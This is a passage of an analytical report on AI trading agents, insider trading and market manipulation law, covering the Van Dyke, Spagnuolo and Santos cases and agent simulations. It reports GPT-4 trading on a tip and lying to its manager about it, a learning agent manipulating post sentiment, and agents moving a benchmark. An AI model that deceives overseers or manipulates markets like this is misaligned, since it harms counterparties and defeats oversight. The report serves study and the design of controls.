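In a later experiment, described in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), an agent could also mislead traders through social media posts. The agent chose how many shares to trade and how positive or negative a post should sound, and a small language model, Llama 3.2, wrote the post. Another simulated trader read the posts and bought or sold according to their tone. The agent learned to increase its profit by manipulating that tone.

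A recognizer that examines only orders and cancellations would miss the posts. The language model's prompt would not reveal their purpose either. The model received recent orders, a feeling about the stock, and instructions to write as an opinionated stock analyst, but no information about the trading agent's holdings. A monitor would have to connect the posts with the agent's trades.

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose spoofing recognizers at several levels. One would run beside each trading model and respond within milliseconds. Another would combine orders across a firm to catch agents that spoof together even though none looks suspicious alone. Regulators could run a third version on data from many firms. The proposal comes with no new experiment.

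Traders optimized against a known detector can adapt to it, although *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that their spoofing then becomes less effective. A low score from the detector used in training is therefore weak evidence that an agent has stopped spoofing. The developer should check the agent with a separate detector not used in training, and in simulated states where its orders are about to trade.

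## Trading on secret information: the Van Dyke charges and a language model given a tip

In April 2026, US authorities accused a soldier, Gannon Van Dyke, of betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, while helping to plan it. They do not allege that he distorted a price or posted a false order. Insider trading law restricts what information a trader can use, so the same purchase can be lawful for a buyer who studied the news and criminal for one who used a classified plan. The developer of a trading agent therefore has to keep track of what information the agent had and where it came from.

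### The duty behind the information

In US law, insider trading means trading on material nonpublic information in breach of a duty. Information is material if it would matter to a reasonable trader. For securities, courts derived the offense mainly from section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, which forbids deception. Traders on an anonymous exchange don't speak to each other, and a trader's silence is deceptive only if he had a duty to speak.

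The US Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980). Vincent Chiarella worked for a firm that printed takeover announcements. The drafts concealed the target companies' names, but he worked them out from other details, bought the companies' shares and made about $30,000. The Court overturned his conviction because he owed the sellers no duty. Under the classical theory, which the Court accepted, a company's officers and employees must either disclose what they know or not trade its shares, because they have a duty to its shareholders.

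In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the Supreme Court held that someone who receives a tip takes on the insider's duty only if the insider breached that duty for a personal benefit and the recipient knew or should have known of the breach. A former officer of an insurance group had told Raymond Dirks, a securities analyst, that the group was faking its assets. Dirks told clients, who sold their shares before the news became public. The officer wanted to expose the fraud, so Dirks had done nothing unlawful.

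In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Court accepted the misappropriation theory, under which the victim of the deception is the source of the information. James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client planned to buy the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but he deceived his firm and its client by secretly using their information. The Court added that he would not have violated section 10(b) if he had told them he planned to trade.

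None of these rulings requires traders to have equal information. In *Dirks*, the Court worried that requiring this would discourage analysts from looking for information. Kyle's informed trader, who corrects a price by buying, would have little reason to do research if he had to publish it first. European Union law comes closer to requiring equal information, since it generally forbids people to trade while they have information that they know, or ought to know, is inside information.

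### From shares to event contracts

Many businesses use commodity markets to trade on their own private information. A grain exporter that has just agreed to a large sale can hedge it with futures before anyone else hears of it. The CFTC kept this legal when it adopted Rule 180.1. Manatt's *The Van Dyke Enforcement Actions* explains that the rule prohibits trading on material nonpublic information that the trader obtained through fraud, deception or a breach of duty.

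Congress was stricter about government secrets. Section 4c(a)(3) of the Commodity Exchange Act forbids federal employees to trade for personal gain on information from their jobs that may affect a price and that the government has not made generally available. Section 4c(a)(4)(C) forbids anyone to steal or misappropriate such information and trade on it. Lawyers call these provisions the "Eddie Murphy rule", after an actor in *Trading Places*, a 1983 film about a stolen crop report. According to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026), neither the Justice Department nor the CFTC had charged insider trading under the rule before the Van Dyke case.

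These provisions are easier to turn into a specification than a general ban on deception is. Liability under section 4c(a)(3) depends largely on facts a developer could record, such as who employed the trader, how he got the information and whether an agency had published it.

Section 4c(a)(4)(C) also covers misappropriation "by any means whatsoever". In *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), the Second Circuit held that a hacker who lies about his identity to reach an unreleased earnings report is being deceptive, but it doubted that merely exploiting a flaw in the code would be. An agent that can search the web might get past a badly secured page without lying to anyone, which might not count as deceptive under section 10(b). If the page held government secrets, the method of taking them would not matter under section 4c(a)(4)(C).

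An event contract pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens, and traders buy and sell these contracts on prediction markets. The CFTC considers them swaps because the payment depends on an event with potential economic consequences. If the CFTC is right, both Rule 180.1 and section 4c(a) apply to them.

### The allegations against Van Dyke

Van Dyke was a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that on December 8, 2025, he signed a nondisclosure agreement in which he promised never to reveal classified or sensitive information about his command's operations in the Western Hemisphere and agreed that the information belonged to the government. It alleges that he then helped plan and carry out the operation to capture Maduro.

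On December 26 he opened an account at Polymarket, a prediction market, after trying to open one at a federally regulated competitor. He put most of his money into a contract that would pay about a dollar a share if Maduro lost power by January 31. The complaint lists these purchases of "Yes" shares.

| Time of purchase | Shares bought |
|---|---|
| December 30, evening | About 14,600 |
| January 1, evening | 73,700 |
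| January 2, morning | About 90,300 |
| January 2, 8:30 to 10:00 p.m. | More than 250,000 |

He bought more than 436,000 shares in total for about $32,538, or 7.4 cents each. American forces captured Maduro early on January 3, and President Trump announced it at 4:21 a.m. The price rose from 37.5 cents to 95.5 cents in the next four minutes. Van Dyke allegedly made a profit of more than $404,000 on this contract. The indictment alleges that he spent $33,934 and made a profit of $409,881 in total, including smaller bets on related contracts, according to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026).

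The CFTC alleges that Van Dyke breached his duty of confidentiality to the government. Its civil complaint cites Rule 180.1 and both parts of section 4c(a). In a separate criminal case, federal prosecutors charged him with offenses including commodities fraud, wire fraud and theft of nonpublic government information, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*.

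### The defense and the state of the case

Van Dyke pleaded not guilty. His lawyers first argued that commodities law did not apply because the bets were gambling, with no direct connection to an economic outcome. At a hearing in October 2026, Judge Margaret Garnett asked them to consider Venezuela's oil wealth. She called the swap "just part of it" and said the core of the alleged crime was a government official's use of confidential information (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). The attempt to dismiss the case failed, but whether the contracts are swaps remained a question for the trial (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

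The defense also argued that the wire fraud charge had no victim, since nobody could work out whom Van Dyke should repay. This argument is weak under the misappropriation theory, because the person deceived is the source of the secret, not the person who took the other side of the bet. A better objection is that wire fraud requires the taking of property. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), the Second Circuit held that a health agency's confidential plans for payment rates were not property under the wire fraud statute. The nondisclosure agreement calls the military information government property, but that wording may not be enough to make it property under the statute. Section 4c(a) avoids the problem because it covers any qualifying information that a federal agency holds or creates.

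The trial opened on December 8, 2026, with the allegation that Van Dyke had traded on a secret still unproven. His lawyer, Mark Garagos, told jurors that Van Dyke had not used nonpublic information and that the order to seize Maduro had not yet been given when Van Dyke placed the bets, according to ABC News' *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro’s capture* (2026).

The timing of the order is a weaker argument than the claim that he used only public information, because a plan can be material before anyone approves it. Suppose a trader starts from the market's estimate of a 7.4% chance that Maduro will fall, then learns that soldiers are rehearsing his capture. If such rehearsals are ten times as likely when Maduro is about to fall as when he is not, then by Bayes' rule the chance rises to about 44%, six times the price of the contract.

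### Why the order data cannot settle it

The alleged purchases would have made sense to anyone who thought the market was underestimating the chance that Maduro would fall. If a buyer puts that chance at p, the expected profit is

436,000 × p − $32,538

The table applies this to three imaginary buyers of the same shares.

| Buyer | Estimated chance | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the market's estimate | 7.4% | About zero |
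| Forecasts from public news | 20% | $55,000 |
| Has read the secret plan | 60% | $229,000 |

The public forecaster and the reader of the plan could both send these orders, at the same times and for the same amounts, and both would pass the tests from the manipulation cases. They meet the criterion from *Wilson* because the shares are worth buying without any linked position. The comparison of rewards from *Phillips* shows no difference, because the payout depends on Maduro's removal, whatever the trades do to the contract's price. Neither buyer places orders with the intent to cancel them.

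Van Dyke allegedly took part in the capture as well as knowing about it, but the insider trading charges do not depend on this. A clerk who had only typed the plan could face the same charges. (Betting on an outcome that one controls raises a separate problem.)

Trading patterns can still give investigators a reason to look. Van Dyke's Polymarket account was new, and he used it only for contracts about Venezuela and made most of his purchases on the last evening. Polymarket flagged the activity and reported it to the government. But an amateur who had just discovered prediction markets might leave a similar record, so investigators also need evidence from outside the order book of what the trader had learned.

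### Michele Spagnuolo and the search rankings

A month after the Van Dyke charges, US authorities brought criminal and civil cases against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer based in Switzerland. He allegedly made about $1.2 million by using confidential data from "Year in Search", Google's annual list of popular searches (Morrison Foerster, *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*). He allegedly looked up the rankings in an internal tool and bet millions of dollars on which celebrities would appear in them, weeks before Google published the list (CBS News, *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*).

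The data belonged to a company, so the provisions on government secrets do not help prosecutors, who have to rely on a duty to Google. Fortune (2026) reports the allegation that the tool displayed "Google Confidential" in red text at the top. That would be good evidence that he knew of the restriction, but the label did not stop him from reading the data. Google told Gizmodo that the tool was available to all employees and that using such information to bet was a serious breach of its policies.

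Spagnuolo's lawyers moved to dismiss the criminal charges on September 2, 2026. Their argument resembles Van Dyke's, judging by the title of Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). The allegations against Spagnuolo are also unproven.

### GPT-4 receives a tip

A language model can trade on secret information even when it recognizes that it should not. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, showed this in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023) by having GPT-4 manage a stock portfolio for an invented firm. The model could read messages, check prices and place trades in a simulated environment, and it wrote its reasoning in a private scratchpad.

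The experimenters put the model under pressure. Its manager wrote that the firm was in trouble and needed better results, its search for promising trades failed, and a colleague predicted a weak market. Another colleague then told it about an unannounced merger, making clear that this was inside information and that the manager disapproved of using it. After the model traded, the manager asked it to explain its decision. If it hid the tip, she asked directly whether it had known about the merger in advance.

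GPT-4 made the forbidden trade in about three-quarters of the runs. In more than 90% of those cases, it hid the real reason from its manager, typically by citing market trends or other public information. When the manager asked directly, it kept to the false account in roughly 90% of cases. In the scratchpad, the model often acknowledged using inside information and weighed the risk of discovery against the firm's need for profit.

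GPT-4 was less likely to use the tip when the experimenters reduced the pressure or made discovery seem more likely. Instructions against illegal conduct greatly reduced insider trading, but even an explicit ban on it did not prevent it entirely. Both the trading and the deception persisted without the scratchpad, so a monitor cannot count on the model to write down that it used the tip.

The scenario tests honesty better than it tests insider trading law, because it includes little detail about how the colleague learned of the merger or what she gained by sharing it. Both matter under *Dirks*, but neither affects whether the model lied to the manager. The scenario was also artificial, with the pressure, the opportunity and the tip all arriving within a few messages.

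GPT-4 is an old model, and its rates do not predict how a current one would behave. Later researchers have used the scenario mainly to study how to detect deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues tested a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its words. They applied it to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in settings that included concealed insider trading. The probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers still judged such probes insufficient as a robust defense.

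A test for deception can also miss an illegal trade. An agent that told its manager about the tip would pass, though its order might still be illegal. An agent that misunderstood the rule and sincerely thought the tip was public would pass too.

### Keeping secrets away from the agent

The surest control is to keep restricted information out of the agent's inputs. A bank that uses language models for both merger advice and trading should run them as separate agents, without shared memory or access to the same messages. Banks already separate their human staff this way. SEC Rule 10b5-1 gives a firm a defense if the individual who decided on a trade did not know the secret information and the firm had reasonable policies to prevent its misuse. The rule was written for human decision-makers, so a firm cannot assume that separating two agents will satisfy it.

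Access limits do not help when someone sends the agent a secret it did not ask for, as happened in the GPT-4 experiment. A second barrier can be a restricted list of companies or events that the agent may not trade, with a gate that checks every order against it. If a separate program had read incoming messages and added the merging companies to the list, the gate would have blocked GPT-4's trade whatever the model wrote in its scratchpad. But a rival could send such a program false tips to stop the agent from trading.

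The list must also cover everything the secret could affect. Van Dyke allegedly bought four different contracts about Venezuela, and the CFTC says Maduro's removal could also have moved oil prices, Venezuelan bonds and the country's currency. A list containing only "Maduro out" would miss most of these. Blocking all oil trading would be much safer, but might stop an airline from hedging its fuel costs.

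The list can itself reveal a secret. If an agent that trades a stock every day stops, other traders may guess that a deal is coming. So banks also keep confidential watch lists, which let trading continue under closer supervision.

### Recording where a prediction came from

A provenance log records each piece of information the agent receives, with its source, the time it arrived and any limits on its use. The log should link each order to the information available to the agent when it sent the order. If the agent summarizes a confidential document, the summary should keep the document's restrictions. Otherwise, the agent could remove them by paraphrasing.

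With such a log, an investigator can test whether a secret affected an order. Let I be everything the agent knew, k the restricted item and π the agent's way of choosing orders. The investigator compares

π(I) with π(I without k)

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the investigator should run the agent many times with the tip and many times without it. If the agent buys in 80 of 100 runs with the tip and in 10 of 100 without it, the tip probably caused most of the purchases. Because this applies the but-for test to an input, the investigator must also remove any notes or summaries based on the tip from the runs without it.

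The weight of this comparison depends on which law applies. Section 4c(a)(3) forbids using the information, so evidence that the agent would have sent the same order without it is relevant. Rule 10b5-1 generally treats a securities trade as based on inside information if the trader was aware of the information, unless an exception applies, such as a trading plan made beforehand. A cautious developer would therefore block an order in securities whenever the agent has restricted information about them, and keep the comparison for investigations.

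The method fails if the secret is in the model's weights, because deleting it from the input does not remove it from the model. A developer who trained a model on a company's internal documents would have to train a second model without them and compare the two. It is much easier to keep confidential documents out of the training data of any model that will trade.

### Secrets inferred from public data

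An agent might also discover a secret without anyone disclosing it. Suppose it combines flight-tracking data, shipping records and official notices to pilots, and concludes that a raid on Caracas is likely. Even if the raid is top secret, the agent has deceived nobody and breached no duty of confidentiality, so trading on this conclusion would ordinarily be lawful under US law, just as an analyst can trade on a clever reading of company accounts. A filter that blocked every order based on a fact the government was keeping secret would forbid some of the most valuable research.

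However, deducing a fact does not by itself make it legal to trade on. Chiarella deduced the names of the takeover targets from confidential drafts. Under the misappropriation theory that the Court accepted 17 years later, his trades could have been a fraud on his employer and its customers. A specification should therefore restrict a conclusion if the agent needed a restricted premise to reach it.

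Some sources are hard to classify. A company might accidentally leave an unpublished report on an open web server, where an agent could find it by guessing the address. Anyone could download the report, but the company has not released it. Under Section 4c(a), government information counts as public only if it has been disseminated in a way that makes it generally available to the trading public, so accessibility alone is not enough. A developer could apply that standard to all sources and have the agent treat such a report as restricted until a person has reviewed it.

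An agent that has both a tip and access to public data is harder to monitor. It could search for news that supports the tipped trade and cite only that news in its explanation. Each article would be public and the argument might be sound, but the agent would not have known where to look without the tip. The log would show that the search began after the tip arrived. To test whether the tip mattered, the investigator should restart the agent from before the tip, so that it has to find the articles on its own.

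## Betting on one's own actions: the Santos settlement

In February 2026 George Santos, a former US congressman, traded contracts on whether he would attend the president's State of the Union address. Santos was trading on his own decision, whereas the charges against Van Dyke depend on someone else's secret. On July 31, 2026, Santos settled the CFTC's first prediction-market manipulation case without admitting wrongdoing. The case concerns outcome manipulation, in which a trader with a position in a contract changes, or falsely signals, the event that decides its payout.

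### The posts and the trades

The contract traded on Kalshi, a prediction market that the CFTC regulates. A "Yes" contract paid $1 if Santos attended, and a "No" contract paid $1 if he did not. The table is based on the summary of the CFTC's order in Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union Event Contract* (2026).

| Date | What Santos posted on X | Price | His trades |
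|---|---|---|---|
| February 12 to 22 | | | Bought Yes |
| February 22, early | Asked whether to wear a serious suit or a "bedazzled" one | Yes rose sharply within hours | Sold all his Yes contracts at a profit |
| February 23 | Called his trip "a nightmare" and suggested that weather might cancel the address | Yes fell substantially | None reported |
| February 23, hours later | Insisted in a video that he would attend | Yes rose again | Began buying No about 40 minutes later |
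| February 24, day of the address | Wrote that watching it on an airport television "was not part of the plan" | No rose significantly | Sold his No contracts at a profit |

Santos was able to make money on both sides of the same question because he sold before the contracts settled. A trader who holds until settlement collects only on the winning side.

The video is the hardest step for a monitor to catch. On this account, Santos had sold his Yes contracts the day before and had not yet bought No, so the video did not help any position he held, but it made No cheaper just before he started buying. Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026) reports that its compliance department likewise found that he meant to move the price of contracts "he intended to purchase". A detector that compared each post only with the agent's current holdings would have missed the video, so it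 should also check what the agent trades in the hours after a post.

The CFTC ordered Santos to give up his profit of $17,569.98 and pay a penalty of $17,500, and it banned him from trading for three years, as Newsday reported. Kalshi had spotted the trades itself, investigated them and referred them to the CFTC. In August, Kalshi suspended him permanently and imposed a penalty of $71,356. Its figures differ slightly from the CFTC's: it says the trading began on February 2 and made a profit of $17,839.57. Santos's lawyer said his client had no intent to deceive anyone. Because the case settled, no court tested the evidence.

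### What the finding rests on

Insider trading law did not apply to Santos because misappropriation requires a trader to deceive the source of his information, and Santos was himself the source. Akin points out that an aide who learned of a canceled flight and traded before the news became public could have faced an insider trading charge, because the aide would have owed a duty to Santos.

The CFTC relied on Rule 180.1 instead. It found that Santos traded a contract "where he could influence the outcome of the underlying event" and acted to move the contract's price. Akin recounts that the CFTC also found that some of his statements were misleading and that he left out material facts about his travel plans.

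Santos's power over the outcome was probably not essential to the charge, since a stranger who invented a story about his travel plans could also break Rule 180.1. But it made his posts more believable and harder to prove false. When he said he would attend, he was stating an intention, so the statement was false only if he did not intend to attend at the time. Forty minutes later he bought No, which is evidence that he did not, although someone who still hoped to travel might have made the same bet because of the weather.

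Santos's question about the suit might have misled readers because he did not mention that he held Yes contracts, though the question itself was not false. Foley & Lardner (2026) report that the CFTC charged him under paragraphs (1) and (3) of Rule 180.1(a), which cover manipulative schemes and fraudulent practices, but not under paragraph (2), which covers untrue or misleading statements. That choice allowed the CFTC to treat the posts and trades as one course of conduct. For a developer, this means that checking whether each post is true is not enough.

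The settlement leaves open whether Santos could have been charged if he had posted nothing, bought No contracts and stayed home to collect on them. He would have told no lies, and the contract would have paid correctly because he would really have been absent. Akin's lawyers think that a trader who deliberately uses his influence over an event could still face a manipulation charge. The argument is plausible after *Phillips*, where the defendant also caused the event that triggered his payout, but Phillips did so with trades that gave a false picture of demand, and staying home gives no such picture. A detector that looks for inaccurate prices wouldn't help either, because the manipulator makes his own bet come true.

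### When changing the outcome pays

For a trader who already holds N one-dollar contracts, changing the outcome is profitable when

N × Δp > C + qF

where Δp is the increase in the probability that the contracts pay, C is the cost of bringing it about, q is the chance of punishment and F is the size of the punishment.

Suppose an agent holds 10,000 Yes contracts and can act to raise the probability of Yes from 0.4 to 0.9. The action would raise the expected value of its contracts by $5,000. If the action costs $1,000 and carries a 10% chance of a $20,000 penalty, its expected cost is $3,000, so the agent would make money on average. With 5,000 contracts, the expected gain would be $2,500, and the agent would lose money on average. The price the agent originally paid for the contracts doesn't affect this calculation.

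False signaling follows the same formula, with Δp as the change in the market price. It is usually cheaper, because a post costs almost nothing and the trader doesn't have to change his plans. But he must sell before other traders learn the truth.

The penalties in this case show how much deterrence depends on detection. The CFTC made Santos give up his profit and fined him about the same amount. A trader who expected only those penalties would still profit on average if the chance of being caught were below one half. If Kalshi's penalty was additional, the fines totaled about five times the profit, which lowers the break-even chance to about one in six. Santos was easy to catch because the contract named him. Investigators would find it harder to connect an anonymous account to an agent that had quietly influenced an event.

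Someone with complete control over an event also has an incentive to do what the market considers less likely. If a contract on his attendance costs 40 cents for Yes and 60 cents for No, he can earn 60 cents a contract by buying Yes and attending, or 40 cents by buying No and staying home. The more strongly prices favor one outcome, the more he can earn per contract by bringing about the other.

### Banning the ability or the conduct

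Kalshi's Rule 5.17(z) removes the need to prove any of this. It bars a trader from any contract whose outcome he can influence, directly or indirectly, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". Santos broke this rule as soon as he traded, whatever he posted. Kalshi also used it against two candidates who had traded contracts on their own campaigns. It fined a candidate for governor of California $2,246.36 and a candidate in Virginia's Democratic primary for the US Senate $6,229.30, and suspended each for five years.

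A gate can easily enforce a ban based on ability, because nobody has to interpret remarks such as a joke about a suit. The developer lists the events that the agent or its owner can affect, and the gate blocks every order in the matching contracts.

Read literally, though, the rule covers far too many people, since every voter has some influence on an election. It also keeps out the people who know the most. According to Mondaq, the CFTC acknowledged in a request for public comment that prices may be more reliable when people with insight into an event can trade, although they may also manipulate the market. Some people with influence over an event have honest reasons to hedge. For example, a festival organizer who might have to cancel because of a storm could use a contract on the cancellation as insurance.

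A ban based on conduct, such as Rule 180.1, does not restrict these traders. But enforcing it takes staff, who must establish what a trader did and why, usually after others have lost money. Randall (2026), in *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'*, reports that US prediction markets listed more than 1,600 event contracts by 2025, while a former director of enforcement said the CFTC's enforcement division had fewer than 100 people.

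The incentive formula suggests a compromise, which is to limit the position according to the amount of influence:

N ≤ C / Δp

This version ignores punishment so that the limit does not depend on a guess about the chance of getting caught. If the agent in the example could raise the probability by 0.5 at a cost of $1,000, it could hold at most 2,000 contracts. A voter with a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an election who held 10,000 contracts would gain only a cent, on average, by voting for the side he bet on, so a limit would hardly affect him. Santos could decide the event at little cost, so his limit would be close to zero. A strict ban on trading by anyone able to influence the event therefore makes sense for contracts that one person can decide at little cost, but much less sense for elections or interest rates.

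The CFTC's staff draw a similar line, but they apply it to the contracts that exchanges list. In September 2026 they issued an advisory on "mention markets", which ask whether a named person will say certain words, attend an event or interact with someone. The staff now presume that such contracts are open to manipulation unless the exchange shows otherwise. They consider four things:

- whether the person has legal or professional obligations that would deter manipulation
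- whether others could manipulate the outcome by putting pressure on the person
- whether the public can verify what the person did
- whether the exchange has surveillance and position controls designed for that contract

The advisory does not ban these contracts. Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a rule proposed in June that likewise favors contracts on a final score over contracts on one player's actions. Keeping a contract off the exchange removes the incentive for every trader, including agents that no regulator knows about. It also prevents people from using the contract honestly.

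### Rewarding forecasts without rewarding sabotage

Economists and computer scientists have asked whether a better payment rule could remove the incentive altogether. Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo studied this in 2009. Suppose a company pays an employee to forecast whether a product will launch on time. The employee reports a probability r, and the company pays

1 − (x − r)²

dollars, where x is 1 if the launch is on time and 0 if it is late. The employee does best by reporting the true probability p, and then expects to earn 1 − p(1 − p). That is 75 cents when p is 0.5, but 91 cents when p is either 0.1 or 0.9. An employee who can sabotage the launch, cutting its chance from 0.5 to 0.1, earns 16 cents more by doing so and forecasting the delay.

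The company could instead pay 2rx − r². Honest reporting still maximizes the employee's expected payment, but that payment is now p², which rises with the chance of a timely launch. Sabotage would cut it from 25 cents to 1 cent.

Shi, Conitzer and Guo worked out which payment rules have this property. They also found that with n forecasters, the company may have to pay on the order of n times as much as it would without this protection. An ordinary exchange cannot provide the protection, because every Yes contract has a No contract on the other side, so somebody always profits if the launch fails.

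In 2016, Mithun Chakraborty and Sanmay Das modeled a market in which two people can affect an outcome and either or both may trade on it beforehand. If a trader thinks the other person probably isn't trading, prices still reflect what the traders know. If both are likely to be trading, they can coordinate on an outcome that pays them both, and the price no longer reflects their beliefs. A market with several influential traders is therefore not necessarily safer than a market with one.

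Taking away the agent's position does not fully solve the problem either. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues showed in 2023 that a forecaster paid only for accuracy can gain from a wrong forecast if people react to it. Suppose a politician is more likely to attend an event when forecasters expect him to, so that a published forecast of r makes the true chance 0.2 + 0.5r. A forecast of 40% is then correct, and under the first payment rule it earns 76 cents on average. A forecast of 0% is wrong, since the true chance is then 20%, but it earns 80 cents on average because it makes the politician's behavior easier to predict.

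For yes-or-no questions where the forecaster has limited influence on the outcome, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules under which the forecast with the best expected score is as close as desired to one that stays accurate after it is published. They proved that this is not possible in general when there are more than two outcomes. A developer can avoid the problem in training by scoring only forecasts that nobody saw before the event.

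### A simulated agent that trades and posts

Byrd's 2025 simulation comes closest to an automated version of Santos's method. In it, a trading agent also controlled the tone of social media posts. Byrd replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one fund over five days. The agent acted about every 30 seconds and was rewarded according to the percentage change in the value of its account. The simulated trader that followed the tone of the posts acted about once a minute.

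Byrd ran 180 trials in which the agent could only trade and another 180 in which it could also post. Posting raised its average daily profit by half, from about $533 to $803, and the average rose for seven of the nine securities. The trader who read the posts lost 14% more. Byrd concluded that the agent had learned to influence this trader for its own benefit.

The profit figures support that conclusion only weakly. The other trader's average loss grew by about $2.50 a day, while the agent's profit grew by $270. Most of the extra money must have come from elsewhere, probably from the replayed orders, which could not react to the agent. Profits also varied widely from trial to trial. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the $270 difference is roughly $200, so chance could plausibly explain it. Comparing results for the same stock on the same day might give a clearer answer,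 but Byrd reports no such comparison. He also does not report whether the agent posted optimistically when it held shares. He tested the agent on the same hours of data that it had trained on.

The experiment is more useful as a demonstration of how misleading posts can arise without a plan to mislead anyone. The trading policy chose only a number for the tone, with no understanding of what it meant. The language model, which had no information about the agent's holdings, also invented events. One post described 10,000 shares "being unloaded in a matter of minutes", which had not happened.

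### Actions a specification must cover

A specification that covers only orders would miss most of what Santos did. The table lists other ways an agent could affect a contract on someone's attendance.

| Action outside the market | Example | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a statement | Posting that the person will attend, then buying No | Ban trading for a set period before and after a related post |
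| Changing the event | Canceling the person's flight | Block contracts on anything the agent or its owner can decide |
| Influencing the person who decides | Sending the person an offer or a threat | Log messages, and block the contract once the agent has contacted the person |
| Changing the evidence used for settlement | Editing the attendance list | Deny the agent the ability to edit any source that settles a contract |
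| Publishing a forecast | Predicting that the person will stay away | Reward only forecasts kept private until the event |

The comparison of rewards from *Phillips*, which can miss profits made by spreading a false rumor, must also be changed to cover these actions. It counts an agent's own trades at their real prices, and Santos traded at prices that his posts had moved. The developer should value such trades at the prices the market would have had without the posts. If an agent's post raises Yes from 40 to 90 cents and the agent sells at 90, the reward should count the sale at 40. The developer can find that price in a simulator by rerunning the session with the posts hidden from the other traders, but would have to estimate it in a real market.

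Limiting what the agent can do is simpler. A developer chooses an agent's tools, whereas nobody can take away a politician's ability to skip a speech. An agent that can only read data and send orders has few ways to change an event. If the developer adds an email account, the agent can try to persuade almost anyone, and Rule 5.17(z), read literally, might then bar it from many of Kalshi's contracts. A firm that needs both email and trading could give them to separate agents, but it would still have to check the two agents' actions together, because its marketing agent might announce a product launch just as its trading agent was buying contracts on the launch date, and neither agent's log would show the connection.

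## A learning agent that moved a benchmark, and the problem of intent

Prosecutors could show a jury that Phillips and Coscia each had a plan. A trading agent rewarded only for profit can learn to push a price in a direction that benefits a linked position without anyone planning it. Researchers at the University of Michigan studied this in a simulated market where one trader also held a stake in a benchmark, a published figure that other contracts use as a reference. US manipulation law depends heavily on someone's state of mind, and in a case like this there may be no person with the required intent.

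### A benchmark based on trades

The best-known benchmark was LIBOR, an estimate of the interest rate at which banks could borrow from one another. More than $300 trillion of loans depended on it, and the banks whose estimates were used to calculate it could gain from a higher or lower figure. After the LIBOR scandal, regulators and traders pressed for benchmarks based on real transactions, which a trader can still move, but only by trading.

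*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) simulated a benchmark of this kind. Ten background traders and one potential manipulator bought and sold a single security over 10,000 time steps. Each trader arrived about 50 times, and each time it withdrew any order it had waiting and sent a new one for a single unit. The security's underlying value varied around 100,000, and each trader combined a rough estimate of that value with private reasons for wanting more or less of the security. At the end, the simulator set the benchmark, β, to the average price of all trades.

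The background traders had no stake in the benchmark. The manipulator's total gain was

M + ψβ

where M is what it gained from trading and ψ is its linked position, either 40 or −40. A positive position gains when the benchmark rises.

Suppose 99 trades have averaged 100,000, and a trader with a linked position of 40 buys one more unit at 100,500, although it is worth only 100,400 to him. He loses 100 on the trade, but the benchmark rises to 100,005, which adds 200 to his linked position. After 999 trades instead of 99, the same purchase would add only 20. The scheme therefore depends on the linked position being large compared with trading in the security.

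In the 2019 study, the manipulator followed a hand-written rule. It chose prices as the other traders did, then shifted each order by a fixed amount in the direction that helped its linked position. The researchers let it choose among shifts of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 and looked for equilibria, in which no trader would gain by changing strategy. They varied the volatility of the security, the quality of the traders' information and the direction of the linked position. In all six resulting markets, they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose a shift of 2,500.

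| Group | Effect of the manipulation |
|---|---|
| Manipulator, from trading | Loses |
| Manipulator, from trading and linked position together | Gains |
| Background traders | Gain |
| All traders together, from trading alone | Lose |
| Holders of the opposite side of the benchmark contract | Lose, if one party's gain on the contract is the other's loss |

The background traders gained because the manipulator gave them better prices than they would otherwise have got. Those prices also led them to make trades that made little sense without the subsidy, so the traders' combined gains from trading fell. The simulation did not include the manipulator's counterparties, so the last row is deduced from how such a contract works.

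*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added strategies generated by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the agent's actions. As before, the manipulator gave up some of its trading gains to earn much more from the benchmark, and the total surplus of everyone trading rose. A developer could produce this behavior by setting the reward to the agent's profit, M + ψβ, and letting the agent learn which orders to place.

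Manipulation is easier in a market of 11 traders than in a heavily traded share, and the background traders followed simple, partly random strategies. The result still shows a weakness in any penalty based on harm to an agent's trading partners. Trading partners lost heavily in Byrd's spoofing simulation, but here they gained. A penalty that counted only their losses would encourage this agent to manipulate more.

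### Profit without a linked position

An agent may profit from its own price impact even if it holds no other position. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies round trips, in which a trader starts and ends with no shares. It counts a round trip as manipulation if the expected profit is positive, an economist's definition that does not require anyone to be deceived.

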